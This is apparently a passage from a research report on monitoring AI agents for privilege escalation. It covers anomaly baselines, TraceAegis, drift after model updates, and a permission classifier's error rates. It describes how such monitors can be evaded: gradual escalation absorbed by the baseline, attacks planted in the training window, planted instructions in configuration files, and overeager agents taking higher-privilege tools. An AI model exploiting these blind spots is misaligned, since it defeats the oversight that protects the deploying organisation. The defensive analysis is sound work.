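Here *r* is the number of different transitions, *p* is the chance that the rarest of them appears in a given session, and δ is the acceptable risk of missing any of them. For a coding agent with 51 transitions, a *p* of 1% and a δ of 5%, the formula gives about 693 sessions. Each agent in the invented fleet runs 25 sessions a day, so the window would be 28 days.

If the rarest transition appears in one session in a thousand, the window grows to 277 days, and by then the agent's tools or model may have changed. The formula also assumes that sessions are independent. Cho and colleagues found that dependence between sessions raised the number needed by about 11% on average.

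### Counting what the agent has done before

The simplest baseline is a list of every tool, resource and role the agent has used. A first-seen test raises an alert when the agent uses one that isn't on the list. A frequency test scores each action by how rare it has been. A common score is surprise, which equals −log₂ *p* bits for an action with probability *p*. An action with a probability of one half scores 1 bit, and every further halving adds another bit.

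A hypothetical agent has 10,000 logged calls across 40 tools. Based on raw call counts, a tool it has never used would have a probability of zero and infinite surprise. Add-one smoothing avoids this by adding one imaginary call to each of the 40 tools and one to an extra slot for unseen tools, which brings the total to 10,041. A tool with 2,500 real calls then has a probability of 2,501/10,041 and scores 2.0 bits of surprise. A tool with one real call scores 12.3 bits. Any unseen tool has a probability of 1/10,041 and scores 13.3 bits.

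The unseen tool scores 13.3 bits whether it converts currencies or creates administrator accounts, because surprise measures only rarity. In the tests of risk-based alerting in the previous section, ranking alerts by rarity alone did slightly worse than chance. A score for privilege escalation therefore needs to combine surprise with some measure of what the tool can do.

How the detector combines the scores in a session also matters. If a session has 199 calls at 2 bits each and one at 13.3 bits, its average is 2.06 bits, barely above that of an ordinary session. Taking the highest score instead would reveal the unusual call, but longer sessions are more likely to produce a high score by chance.

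### Order, combinations and connections

More complex models follow a similar routine. *LLM4Log* (2026), a survey of methods for analysing ordinary software logs, describes it as dividing the log into sessions or time windows, encoding each one for the model, and computing a score.

A Markov model scores each action by how unlikely it is given the previous one. Suppose the invented agent assigned roles 500 times in its 10,000 calls, so that a role assignment scores an unremarkable 4.3 bits on frequency alone. The agent looked up an approval 500 times, and 480 of those lookups led directly to a role assignment. It read a support ticket 1,000 times and never assigned a role directly afterwards. With the same smoothing, a role assignment scores 0.2 bits after an approval lookup and 10.0 bits after a ticket. The model can therefore detect a skipped approval even though the agent often assigns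 roles.

An n-gram model extends this to longer sequences but needs much more data. Forty tools allow 1,600 pairs and 64,000 triples, so 10,000 calls can't cover most of the triples.

Cho and colleagues built this kind of model from twelve public collections of agent traces. Each type of action became a state in a diagram, with arrows to the actions that had followed it. The diagrams had only 7 to 43 states, and knowing the previous action reduced the entropy of the next one by 51% to 68%. On the collections where they tested rejection, the diagrams rejected every random sequence and at least 99.9% of shuffled ones. An attack is unlikely to resemble a random or shuffled sequence, since an agent that follows planted instructions still makes its calls in a sensible order. Cho and colleagues also used features of the agent's behaviour in each state to predict which tasks would fail, with AUROCs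 of up to 0.94, but they did not test the method on privilege escalation.

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct it. If developers train it on normal sessions, it should reconstruct similar sessions well and unusual ones badly, so the size of the error serves as the score. For example, a support agent might normally read about one customer record per ticket. Sessions with 2 tickets and sessions with 60 records are both common, but a session with 2 tickets and 60 records would be hard to reconstruct. A large error doesn't show what was unusual, so an analyst still has to work that out.

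A graph model represents agents, credentials and resources as points, and accesses as lines between them. Suppose an agent reads a configuration file, finds another team's token in it and uses the token to open that team's database. Reading configuration files and opening databases may both be routine for this agent, but the graph would contain a new path from the agent, through another team's credential, to a database it had never reached. A graph can also link an agent that reads customer records to another that emails them out, if the log includes the message between them.

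### Learning rules from traces

A detector can also derive explicit rules from an agent's past traces. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this using only the inputs, outputs and order of the tool calls that pass through a gateway. The system does not need the agent's prompts or reasoning, which a company may be unable to see if it bought the agent from a vendor.

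One of the test agents directs patients to hospital departments. It fetches a list of symptom keywords, calls another tool to find out which departments to recommend, and then fetches a checklist from each one. A patient with ankle pain and psychological distress needs orthopaedics and psychiatry, and the agent may contact the two departments in either order.

TraceAegis starts by giving each tool a level based on its earliest position in any normal trace. For example, the keyword tool gets level 1 and the recommendation tool gets level 2. Orthopaedics comes third in some traces and psychiatry in others, so both get level 3. An algorithm then adjusts the levels until they are consistent across all the traces. Tools on the same level may appear in any order.

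TraceAegis uses these levels to split each trace into short units. The patient's trace becomes one unit that ends in orthopaedics and another that ends in psychiatry. The clinic has 18 departments, so there are 306 ordered pairs of departments but only 18 such units. TraceAegis can therefore accept a new combination of departments.

A language model then writes a rule for each unit, linking conditions to an action, such as knee pain to an orthopaedics visit. It merges the rules for units with the same sequence of tools, so knee pain and arm pain both become accepted reasons for an orthopaedics visit.

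When a new trace arrives, TraceAegis splits it the same way and flags it if any unit is unfamiliar. If all the units are familiar, a language model compares their conditions with the rules. One similar item in each set of conditions is enough for a match, even if there are extra items. This allows for patients with unusual combinations of symptoms, but a manipulated trace might also pass if it includes one familiar symptom.

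Liu and colleagues tested the system on this agent and on one that submits purchase requests. For each agent, they generated 1,300 normal traces and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal traces contained an unfamiliar sequence, such as one in which the agent searched the disk for sensitive files. The other half had a familiar sequence with the wrong content, such as matching back pain with psychiatry. The table compares TraceAegis with the same language models judging the traces without it.

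| Detector | Triage: recall | Triage: precision | Purchasing: recall | Purchasing: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 alone | 77.7% | 94.0% | 75.7% | 95.0% |
| TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3 | 96.3% | 96.7% | 93.3% | 93.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B alone | 77.7% | 97.5% | 49.0% | 95.5% |
| TraceAegis with GPT-OSS-120B | 97.0% | 92.7% | 93.3% | 94.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B alone | 76.0% | 59.2% | 34.7% | 98.1% |
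| TraceAegis with Gemma-3-27B | 93.3% | 72.2% | 71.3% | 76.7% |

Recall rose in every comparison, but the precision figures come from a test in which abnormal traces were common. Liu and colleagues do not state how they divided the normal traces between training and testing, although their accuracy figures are consistent with a test set of 300 normal and 300 abnormal traces. If so, TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3 wrongly flagged about 10 of the 300 normal triage traces, a false-positive rate of 3.3%. At that rate, its precision would be about 2.8% instead of 96.7% if one trace in a thousand were abnormal. The false-positive rate is also uncertain because the test had so few normal traces, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 6%.

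The improvement in recall can make alerts less reliable. GPT-OSS-120B alone wrongly flagged about 6 of the 300 normal triage traces, compared with about 23 when it ran inside TraceAegis. When abnormal traces are rare, an alert from the model alone would be about three times as likely to be real, although the model alone would miss many more abnormal traces.

On the purchasing agent, TraceAegis caught all 150 unfamiliar sequences with every language model tested, but only 64 to 130 of the 150 familiar sequences with wrong content, depending on the model. This weakness matters for privilege escalation because a familiar sequence with wrong content resembles an agent misusing a tool it normally uses. On the triage agent, however, TraceAegis caught slightly more of the traces with wrong content than of the unfamiliar sequences with four of the five language models. Removing the hierarchy lowered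 the GPT-OSS version's accuracy on triage from 94.7% to 42.0%, which is worse than guessing if half the test set was abnormal.

Liu and colleagues also tested TraceAegis on a technology company's agent for finding software vulnerabilities. Company testers manipulated the order of the agent's calls, for example by hiding instructions in a configuration file that made it write its report before checking the code at runtime. TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 such cases (94.3%), but Liu and colleagues do not report how many normal traces it flagged. This agent and both benchmark agents follow largely fixed workflows. A general coding agent has many more legitimate ways to do its job, so the same method would probably raise more false alerts on it.

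### New agents and peer groups

A new agent has no history, so a first-seen test would flag everything it did. One solution is to borrow from similar agents by blending the agent's own counts with their frequencies:

*p* = (*n* + *mq*) / (*N* + *m*)

Here *n* is the number of times the agent has used the tool, *N* is the agent's total number of calls, and *q* is the tool's share of calls made by the agent's peers. The value *m* sets how much weight the peers get. With *m* = 5,000, the peers' behaviour counts as much as 5,000 of the agent's own calls.

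The next table applies this to the invented agent with 10,000 calls.

| Tool | Agent's own calls | Share among peers | Surprise from own history | Blended surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common everywhere | 2,500 | 0.2 | 2.0 bits | 2.1 bits |
| This agent's speciality | 50 | 0.000001 | 7.6 bits | 8.2 bits |
| Unseen, fairly common among peers | 0 | 0.002 | 13.3 bits | 10.6 bits |
| Unseen, very rare among peers | 0 | 0.000001 | 13.3 bits | 21.5 bits |

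The two unseen tools look the same in the agent's own history, but their blended scores differ by 11 bits. The agent's speciality stays fairly unsurprising because the agent has used it 50 times, even though its peers almost never do. On the agent's first day, *n* and *N* are both zero, so *p* equals *q* and the score depends entirely on the peers. The tool that is fairly common among peers would score 9.0 bits that day, rising to 10.6 bits after 10,000 calls without the tool and 13.4 bits after 100,000.

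Peer groups can also hide an escalation. Suppose the new agent only answers questions about invoices, but the company groups it with agents that manage accounts. If the new agent used a password-reset tool, the comparison with its peers would lower its score because the tool is fairly common in that group, even though the agent's job gives it no reason to use the tool.

Grouping agents by their tools and tasks is probably better than grouping them by language model. Cho and colleagues combined the traces of four models on the same simulated customer-service tasks into one diagram, which accounted for every step each model took. They conclude that the surrounding system shapes behaviour more than the model does. The result is weaker than it sounds because the diagram already included behaviour from all four models. It also shows only that the models made the same transitions, possibly at different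 rates.

A company can also keep baselines for individual users and for the whole organisation. A user's history can show that a request is unusual for that person, which might reveal a stolen account or someone misusing an agent. But if the agent's actions go into the same history, the user will appear to run far more commands than before, at all hours. An organisation-wide baseline is useful for very rare actions, since only a large pool of calls can establish that a tool accounts for one call in a million. The invented fleet makes a million calls a day, so such a tool would be called about once a day across all 200 agents.

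If there are no suitable peers, the company can start from what the software is supposed to do. Microsoft describes having an AI agent read an application's code, dependencies and documentation and draft rules for its expected behaviour, which people then review. The method is for ordinary services, whose behaviour is easier to predict from their code than an agent's is. For an agent, the equivalent sources would include its instructions and its list of tools. These describe what the developer expected, so they may omit legitimate uses the developer didn't foresee.

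### Contaminated training windows

A baseline counts everything in its training window as normal, including any escalations. Suppose an attacker already controls the invented agent and makes it use the very rare tool ten times before the window closes. The blended surprise for that tool would fall from 21.5 to 10.6 bits, the same as for an unseen tool that is fairly common among peers, and a first-seen test would never flag the tool again.

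At the fleet's base rate of 0.002%, a window of 10,000 actions has about an 18% chance of containing at least one escalation, if escalations occur independently. About 36 of the 200 agents would therefore have at least one escalation in their window.

Routine overreach is a bigger problem because it is much more common. In the tests of tool choice, some models used a higher-privilege tool in most scenarios. If a baseline were built from such an agent, using the workspace-wide tool would count as normal, and switching to the narrow calendar tool might even trigger an alert. Comparing the agent with its peers would not help if they ran the same model and had the same habit. A baseline can only show that an agent has changed, so someone has to check that its original behaviour was acceptable.

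A person can review an agent's baseline directly if the agent uses few tools. The invented agent used only 40, so its owner could check those tools, and the roles and resources it used, before approving the baseline. The owner could also build the baseline from supervised test runs, which are less likely to contain attacks but may leave out unusual legitimate work.

Some methods filter the data automatically. Cho and colleagues drop a transition that appears only once, unless it is the only way to continue from that point. This would remove rare legitimate steps as well as single malicious ones, but keep a malicious step that an attacker repeated.

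The baseline also needs a rule for adding new activity. It can use a rolling window, such as the last 30 days, or gradually reduce the weight of old counts. For example, multiplying every count by 0.977 each day halves a count's weight after about 30 days. Actions under investigation should stay out of the baseline until an analyst clears them, or a repeated attack will come to look normal. In TraceAegis, new traces can add relations between tools but can't remove those already learned. A malicious sequence that enters the training data could therefore stay acceptable until someone rebuilds the baseline without it.

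### What AWS and Microsoft document

The large cloud providers supply tools for building baselines but leave many of the decisions to their customers. Amazon Web Services (AWS) advises customers to choose meaningful metrics for each agent, turn on anomaly detection for those metrics in its CloudWatch monitoring service, and establish baselines during normal operation. It also suggests setting alarms on the agent's automatic evaluation scores as an early warning. Using normal operation as the baseline is sound, but the customer must already know that the agent is behaving properly.

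Microsoft does not provide one standard baseline. Its *Create custom analytics rules for agent anomaly detection* explains that the built-in rules cover known threats, but that no generic template can fully capture the pattern of each organisation's agents, data and identities. Customers write their own queries over the logs, define normal behaviour for each agent identity and adjust the thresholds by testing them on real data. Microsoft rates the effort as medium. For a company with hundreds of agents, the work could be considerable unless it groups similar agents together.

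### Are agents more predictable than people?

Baselines would be easier to build for agents than for people if agents behaved more predictably, but the available measurements don't establish that they do. The guide *Behavioral Anomaly Detection for Agents* states that agents have "more constrained, predictable behavior than humans" because developers usually build an agent's logic for one deployment.

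In the closest comparison, *Beyond Task Completion* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), six people and an agent running on a DeepSeek model carried out the same 84 tasks in text-based terminal programs. The agent did each task three times, starting fresh each time. Hu and colleagues compared the sequences of keys using four measures of similarity, each scored from 0 to 100. The agent's runs were more alike than the people's attempts on all four measures. The agent's runs scored between 74 and 86 against each other, depending on the measure, while two people's attempts scored 29 on one measure and 63 on another.

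The study by Hu and colleagues shows that one agent resembles itself more than different people resemble each other. But a behavioural baseline compares a person with their own past, and the study did not test how closely each person repeats their own behaviour. Someone who has done the same job for years might be as regular as the agent. The study also covers only a few agent configurations and counts keystrokes rather than tool calls.

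Other studies show that an agent's behaviour varies from run to run even when the task is the same. In Yagubyan's tests, the similarity between the tool sequences of two runs averaged 0.87, where 1 means identical. Averages for individual models ranged from 0.71 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.92 for GPT-4.1-mini. When the request was vague, the average across all six models fell to 0.79. The models averaged 1.6 to 3.3 different sequences per task over ten runs, so a rule that accepted only the sequence from one earlier run would flag some legitimate repeats. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found a similar spread over 8,000 runs, from 2.3 different sequences per task for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.2 for Llama 3.1 70B.

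Newer models still vary between runs. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times per task on two benchmarks, with the randomness setting at zero wherever users could change it. The models chose similar types of action each time but varied the order, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that, across 50 repeated tasks, scores varied between runs on 18% of tasks for the most consistent model and 46% for the least consistent.

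A baseline has to cover new tasks as well as repeated ones, because real agents receive new tasks all the time. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that an agent can be consistent when it repeats a task but follow no coherent strategy across different tasks. A baseline built from password resets may therefore be a poor guide to how the same agent handles a migration.

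People can be quite predictable. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) cites an analysis of the digital activity of 2,148 German users that found an average predictability of about 85%, and attributes this mainly to when people act rather than how they act. This figure uses a different measure from the similarity scores for agents, so the two can't be compared.

Because escalation is rare, most alerts could still be false even if agents were more regular on average. For now, the repeated runs give more support to baselines that count types of action than to those that require actions in a particular order, except for agents with a fixed workflow.

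## When does a baseline stop describing the agent?

A baseline describes how an agent behaved during the training window. If developers have since replaced the model, rewritten the prompt or added tools, or if users have brought new kinds of work, the detector is comparing the agent's current behaviour with an outdated baseline.

A baseline can become outdated through drift. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) distinguishes data drift, in which the inputs change over time, from concept drift, in which the right response to the same input changes. Baselines are affected in similar ways. If an agent gets a new mail tool, its behaviour changes but remains legitimate, so the detector raises false alerts. If a company moves an agent from payroll to recruitment and forgets to remove its access to salary files, reading those files becomes an escalation, but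 the detector raises no alert because the agent has always read them.

### Ordinary changes and the alerts they cause

The table shows how common changes would affect the features in the previous section.

| Change | Features that move | What the detector reports |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Number of calls, choice of commands, order of calls | Unusual rates and sequences from every agent on that model, starting on the same day |
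| New prompt or surrounding software | How often the agent calls tools, and which tools it uses for the same job | A jump or drop in activity, and heavy use of tools that used to be rare |
| New tool | Share of calls to each tool, order of calls | First use of a tool, then unfamiliar sequences around it |
| New task | Resources, types of argument, roles | First access to a file or database, sometimes with a new role |
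| New user | Resources and the mix of tasks | Requests that are rare for this agent, even if they are routine in the user's job |

Updating an agent's model can change its behaviour substantially. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) analysed 143,209 recorded runs of coding agents. On the same 110 tasks, with the same surrounding software, GPT-5.4 averaged 24.4 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 12.8. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the share of file reads that used one command for printing selected lines rose from 6.9% to 58.8%, while file reading fell only from 32.3% to 28.4% of all actions. A baseline of exact commands would therefore raise many more false alerts after that update than a baseline of action types.

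Checking that the agent still does its job would not reveal such a change. Badertdinov and Golubev compared 60 pairs of agents that ran in the same software and solved almost the same share of tasks. In 58 pairs, the two agents differed measurably on at least three of six features, such as the number of actions and how often they ran tests.

A model update can also produce behaviour that resembles an attack. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) benchmarks agents whose surroundings change over time. In its tests, GPT-5.4 looked up records of past work 0.14 times per task and GPT-5.5 did so 6.41 times, though both made similar numbers of calls to the systems they were working on. After an upgrade from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, a detector would register about 46 times as many lookups, which might look like a search for credentials.

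One release can include changes that lower an agent's action count and others that raise it. According to Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (2026), Opus 4.7 calls tools less often than Opus 4.6 and starts fewer subagents (helper agents that take on part of a task). But the release also moved users who had never chosen an effort level to a higher one, which tends to increase the number of actions. In Badertdinov and Golubev's data, the later Opus 4.8 took 39.8 actions per task in Claude Code at high effort and 54.4 at the next level up.

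A baseline can also become outdated when something around the model changes. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) found that a template showing the format of a tool call was enough to raise Qwen3-8B's probability of making one to nearly 100%. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 made roughly 1.5 to 2 times as many tool calls in their developers' own coding software as in a minimal alternative. For companies that train their own models, training can also change the agent's behaviour. In *LEGO-RL* (2026), reinforcement learning raised the number of tool-calling turns per task from 69.9 to 106.7 in one agent framework.

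The company may not know about a change. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) notes that providers can update a hosted model's weights, safety policies or servers without changing the address that customers' software uses. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a possible example. A measure of GPT-4o's influence as an evaluator averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026, but was zero in all eight runs in June with the same dated version of the model. The study attributes the difference to an unannounced update, but this is an inference from a single case.

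### Tools the detector has never seen

New tools cause an additional problem for detectors trained on labelled attacks. Abbasi and colleagues, whose detectors raised mostly false alerts at a 2% attack rate, also tested them with unfamiliar tools. They define tool coverage as the share of test calls that use a tool from the legitimate training sessions. If an agent makes 100 calls and 30 go to a new calendar tool, coverage is 70%.

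A random share of AgentDrift's 103 tool names was hidden at test time to lower coverage without changing anything else. The table compares results at full and zero coverage, using the same alert thresholds.

| Detector | AUROC: all tools known | AUROC: no tools known | False-positive rate: all known | False-positive rate: none known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on behaviour | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28.4% | 28.4% |
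| Regression on behaviour and tools | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19.2% | 65.7% |
| Neural network on call sequence | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 73.7% |

The detector that performed best on familiar tools performed worst on unfamiliar ones. At 77.5% coverage, the regression with tool counts scored 0.853 and the one without them scored 0.830. At 48.3% coverage, the regression with tool counts scored 0.825, roughly level with the other, and at lower coverage it scored lower than the other. The neural network fell below the regression with tool counts somewhere between 77.5% and 48.3% coverage.

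The rankings reverse because unfamiliar tools produce inputs that were absent from the detectors' training data. The neural network represents each tool as a list of numbers learned during training, with one extra list for all unknown tools. No training session contained an unknown tool, so the network never learned useful values for that list. When Abbasi and colleagues held out a whole field of work and all its tools, the tool inputs raised the network's scores for legitimate sessions by an average of 6.5 in log odds, which multiplies the estimated odds of an attack by about 680.

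The regression counts calls to each known tool, so a session that uses only new tools has zero for every count. In the held-out fields, this multiplied the estimated odds of an attack by between 5 and 7 for every session. Raising all the odds by the same factor doesn't change the ranking, but it pushes many more legitimate sessions over the threshold. The ranking still gets worse, because it now depends entirely on the behavioural features, whose weights were fitted to work alongside the tool counts.

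Dropout, which randomly hides some inputs during training, largely fixes this. Abbasi and colleagues replaced each tool in the network's training sequences with the unknown-tool marker 20% of the time, so the network learned to score sessions with missing tool names. With no known tools, its AUROC rose from 0.674 to 0.794, slightly above the regression with tool counts (0.787). Its false-positive rate stayed between 5.3% and 7.0% at every level of coverage, and it did no worse on familiar tools. But dropout can't replace the missing information, and the simple regression on behaviour still ranked sessions better when every tool was new.

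New tasks had no measurable effect on AUROC when the tools stayed the same. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, found a large effect in a data set where different tasks use different tools. One detector, which used tool names, a numerical code for the arguments and response lengths, had an AUROC of 0.898 when the training and test sessions could share tasks and 0.640 when they could not. Zavrak concludes that the detector had partly memorised which tools went with which task.

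A detector's threshold can fail even when its ranking stays accurate. Abbasi and colleagues also tested a detector that converts the text of each step into numbers, so it treats a new tool's name like any other text. Its AUROC stayed above 0.90 in all five held-out fields, but in three of them its false-positive rate rose from 0.1% on familiar tools to between 4.6% and 10.6%. In the invented fleet, with 5,000 sessions a day, that would raise false alerts from about five a day to between 230 and 530. In the other two fields, the detector missed many more attacks. A team can restore the old number of alerts by choosing a new threshold, which requires no labelled cases, but this doesn't improve the ranking.

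These tests are more extreme than most real changes, since AgentDrift's fields share no tools. When Abbasi and colleagues held out parts of AgentDojo instead, the reversal between the two regressions did not appear consistently.

### Testing on a different benchmark

The detectors trained on AgentDrift performed at about chance on AgentDojo, with AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.52 (0.5 is chance). AlignmentCheck, the monitor trained on neither benchmark, scored 0.930. Unfamiliar tools can't fully explain the failure, because the detectors that read text also failed. The same designs scored between 0.741 and 0.996 when Abbasi and colleagues trained them on AgentDojo and tested them on other AgentDojo tasks, so AgentDojo sessions did contain usable signals.

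The trained detectors had probably learned patterns specific to how each benchmark was made. The templates that identified AgentDrift's attacks don't exist in AgentDojo, but five fixed phrases appear in 99.6% of AgentDojo's compromised sessions and in none of its legitimate ones. A rule that only searches for these phrases has an AUROC of 0.998. The behavioural regression relied heavily on the length of tool outputs. Short outputs were a sign of attack in AgentDrift, but in AgentDojo the compromised sessions had slightly longer outputs than the legitimate ones.

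AlignmentCheck checks whether each action serves the user's request, without reading tool outputs, and that test applies equally well to both benchmarks. This may explain its success, but that can't be established from the study because the benchmarks' tools, tasks, attacks and labels all differ. Meta had evaluated AlignmentCheck's prompt on AgentDojo before releasing it, so the score may be too high.

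### How quickly to update

Updating a baseline keeps it accurate after legitimate changes, but it can also lead the detector to treat an escalation as normal. Suppose an agent opens 100 folders a day, its baseline is a running average of the daily count, and the detector raises an alert whenever a day's count is more than 25% above the baseline. The table compares an average that gives each new day a weight of 20% with one that gives it a weight of 2%.

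| Event | Fast updating (20%) | Slow updating (2%) |
|---|---|---|
| One agent opens 2% more folders every day | No alert, even after 100 days, when it opens 724 folders | First alert on day 13, when it opens 129 folders |
| A new model doubles the number of folders that all 200 agents open | 1,000 alerts over 5 days | 9,200 alerts over 46 days |

With fast updating, the baseline closely follows the gradual increase, so the detector never raises an alert. The increase can happen without an attacker, since users might ask for a little more each week without anyone deciding that the agent should have access to seven times as many folders. With slow updating, the detector catches the increase within two weeks, but analysts then get many alerts about the new model for a month and a half.

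A company could use a fast-updating baseline for daily alerts and also compare each agent every month with one that someone has approved. After 30 days, the agent in the example would be 81% above the approved level. The company could also let the baseline adjust automatically to changes in speed or volume, but require approval before adding a new role or credential to it. None of this would catch an intruder who keeps to the agent's usual activities, because those actions match the baseline however often the company updates it.

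Analysts' decisions can also guide updates. Microsoft's Entra ID Protection builds a baseline for each agent and flags unfamiliar resources and sudden increases in sign-ins. An administrator can mark an alert as safe so that the system avoids flagging similar activity. If the administrator only dismisses the alert, the system keeps flagging such activity. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) describes a detector that learns from users' verdicts on its alerts but that tests each retrained version against the original before adopting it. The test guards against updates that make the detector worse on known cases, but it offers less protection if users repeatedly approve small expansions of access.

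### Baselines for each version

*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes that when the provider releases a new model version, the company should suspend the agent, discard the old baseline and let the agent return only after building and validating a new one. Otherwise, the old baseline could cause false alarms or give a false sense of security. But the coding agent in the previous section needed 28 days of work to show all its normal transitions. Most companies probably wouldn't suspend an agent for that long, so they would have to rely on test runs, which can miss unusual work.

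An agent's version should include its prompt, tools, settings and surrounding software as well as its model. Badertdinov and Golubev summarised the behaviour of 111 combinations of model, software and settings in eight averages each, and could then recognise a combination from its work on different codebases 85.1% of the time. The rate was about the same among the 107 combinations that used the same software, so the model itself affects behaviour. Agents on different models may therefore need separate baselines even if they share tools and tasks. But the averages came from many runs, and differences in the tasks may have helped, so a single session would be much harder to recognise.

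Testing an update before deployment can reveal changes before they cause alerts. *RADE* (2026) suggests running the old and new versions on a fixed set of requests and measuring how often they choose a different type of outcome, such as answering, refusing or authorising an action:

*D* = Pr[*g_t*(*x*) ≠ *g_{t+1}*(*x*)]

Here *g_t*(*x*) is the outcome that version *t* chooses for request *x*. If the two versions choose different outcomes for 40 of 500 requests, *D* is 8% and someone can inspect those 40. The measure misses changes within a type of outcome. For example, both versions might authorise a role assignment, but one might assign the billing reader role and the other the administrator role. Agents also vary between runs, so the company should run the old version twice to see how much difference is normal.

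*Test Before You Deploy* recommends automatic checks that block an update until it passes. A company can't block an update that its provider makes silently, but it could detect one by running the same requests every week.

### Finding when behaviour changed

A change-point test estimates when a series of measurements moved to a new level. If all 200 agents change on the day of a release, the release is the likely cause, and an analyst can handle the alerts as one case. If only one agent changes, and nobody has updated it, the change deserves a closer look. The test doesn't identify the cause, so an agent hijacked on release day could go unnoticed among the others. A gradual increase is also harder to date than a sudden one.

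Testing many features produces false alarms. Badertdinov and Golubev repeatedly split the runs of a single agent configuration into two halves and compared them. The halves appeared to differ on at least one of six features in 30.5% of comparisons, although nothing had changed. Requiring differences on at least three features reduced the false alarm rate to 0.8%, but would miss an escalation that affected only one or two.

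Some changes in an agent's behaviour are temporary. In *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents*, agents averaged 10.7 rounds of tool calls per task before their environment changed, 12.7 on the first task afterwards and 11.2 by the fourth. A team that rebuilt the baseline immediately after the change would record the temporary increase as normal.

### Trial periods without alerts

After releasing a new version of the agent, a team can let the detector log its alerts without sending them to analysts. The log shows how many alerts the new version would cause, so the team can adjust the threshold before analysts start receiving them. However, a real escalation during the trial could go unnoticed and become part of the new baseline. Alerts that don't depend on the baseline, such as one for any new administrator role, should therefore stay on.

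The trial also has to be long enough. One of Microsoft's sign-in checks for people learns a new user's behaviour for 14 days or 10 logins, whichever comes first. If each session requires a login, an agent in the fleet would reach 10 logins and end that learning period in less than half a day.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) and its international partners advise organisations to introduce agents in stages and limit them to low-risk tasks. This reduces the damage that an unnoticed escalation could do during a trial. However, an organisation that builds a baseline from low-risk tasks will need to rebuild it when it gives the agent more important work.

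### Accounts shared by several agents

When agents share an account, the account's baseline can shift even if none of the agents has changed. Suppose a coding agent makes 40 calls per session and a support agent makes 5. If the account normally has four support sessions for every coding session, the average is 12 calls per session. In a week with equal numbers of each, the average rises to 22.5. The detector measures nearly twice the usual activity, although both agents are behaving as before. Updating either agent also makes the whole account's baseline out of date.

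The same thing happens when a coding agent starts using a developer's account. Some of the agent's actions may look like an intruder's, as in the Sophos alerts.

Separate accounts remove this source of noise, but each agent then has less history, so each baseline takes longer to build. Temporary subagents are especially difficult because they may finish their work before they have any useful history. The company could keep one baseline for each type of subagent, although a legitimate change in their mix of tasks could still set off alerts.

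## Does a classifier that reads the user's request judge actions better?

A baseline describes what an agent usually does, but not what anyone asked it to do. It would flag the forty administrator accounts in the first section's migration example, although the user's request called for all of them. Conversely, if an agent deletes old branches from a shared server every week, a baseline will accept another deletion even when the user wanted to remove only the local copies.

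A classifier that compares each action with the request could judge both cases correctly. It needs no training window, so it can work on an agent's first day. The best-documented example in everyday use is auto mode, a setting in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced it in March 2026 as a safer alternative to a setting that skips permission checks. Auto mode's classifier blocked the administrator role in the billing incident.

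### How auto mode decides

Claude Code first checks a tool call against a fixed list of tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and searches, and against any rules the user has written. Calls that match the list run immediately. Edits to files inside the project also run immediately, because the user can review them later through version control. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

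The classifier, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch, works in two stages. The first gives a yes-or-no answer without reasoning and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, the second stage receives the same input but reasons step by step before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage runs only occasionally.

The classifier's instructions list more than twenty kinds of action to block, such as disabling logs, searching for usable credentials and changing shared resources that the agent didn't create. They list a few exceptions, such as installing software packages that the project already declares. The classifier then checks whether the user authorised the action. Anything the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not an instruction.

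The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its calls. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already approved something. It removed the results because they may contain planted instructions. A separate program scans the results and warns the agent about suspicious text. The classifier therefore can't check facts that appear only in a result. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the name in a query or made it up.

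Anthropic also tested the classifier with other inputs. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made it worse at catching overeager actions. Removing the user's messages produced the fewest misses of any version, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic gives no figures for this comparison, but the results suggest that reading the request mainly prevents false blocks, though it also causes some extra misses.

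Delegation needs an additional check because a subagent receives the delegating agent's instruction as if it were a user's request, so everything in it appears authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the task before the handover, while the original request is still available for comparison. It also checks the subagent's actions at the end, in case planted instructions hijacked it during the task.

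### Published error rates

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. One set contained overeager actions from real sessions, which an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. Another contained synthetic exfiltration attempts, meaning attempts to send private data outside the company.

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tool calls from employees' ordinary work | Legitimate actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
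| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

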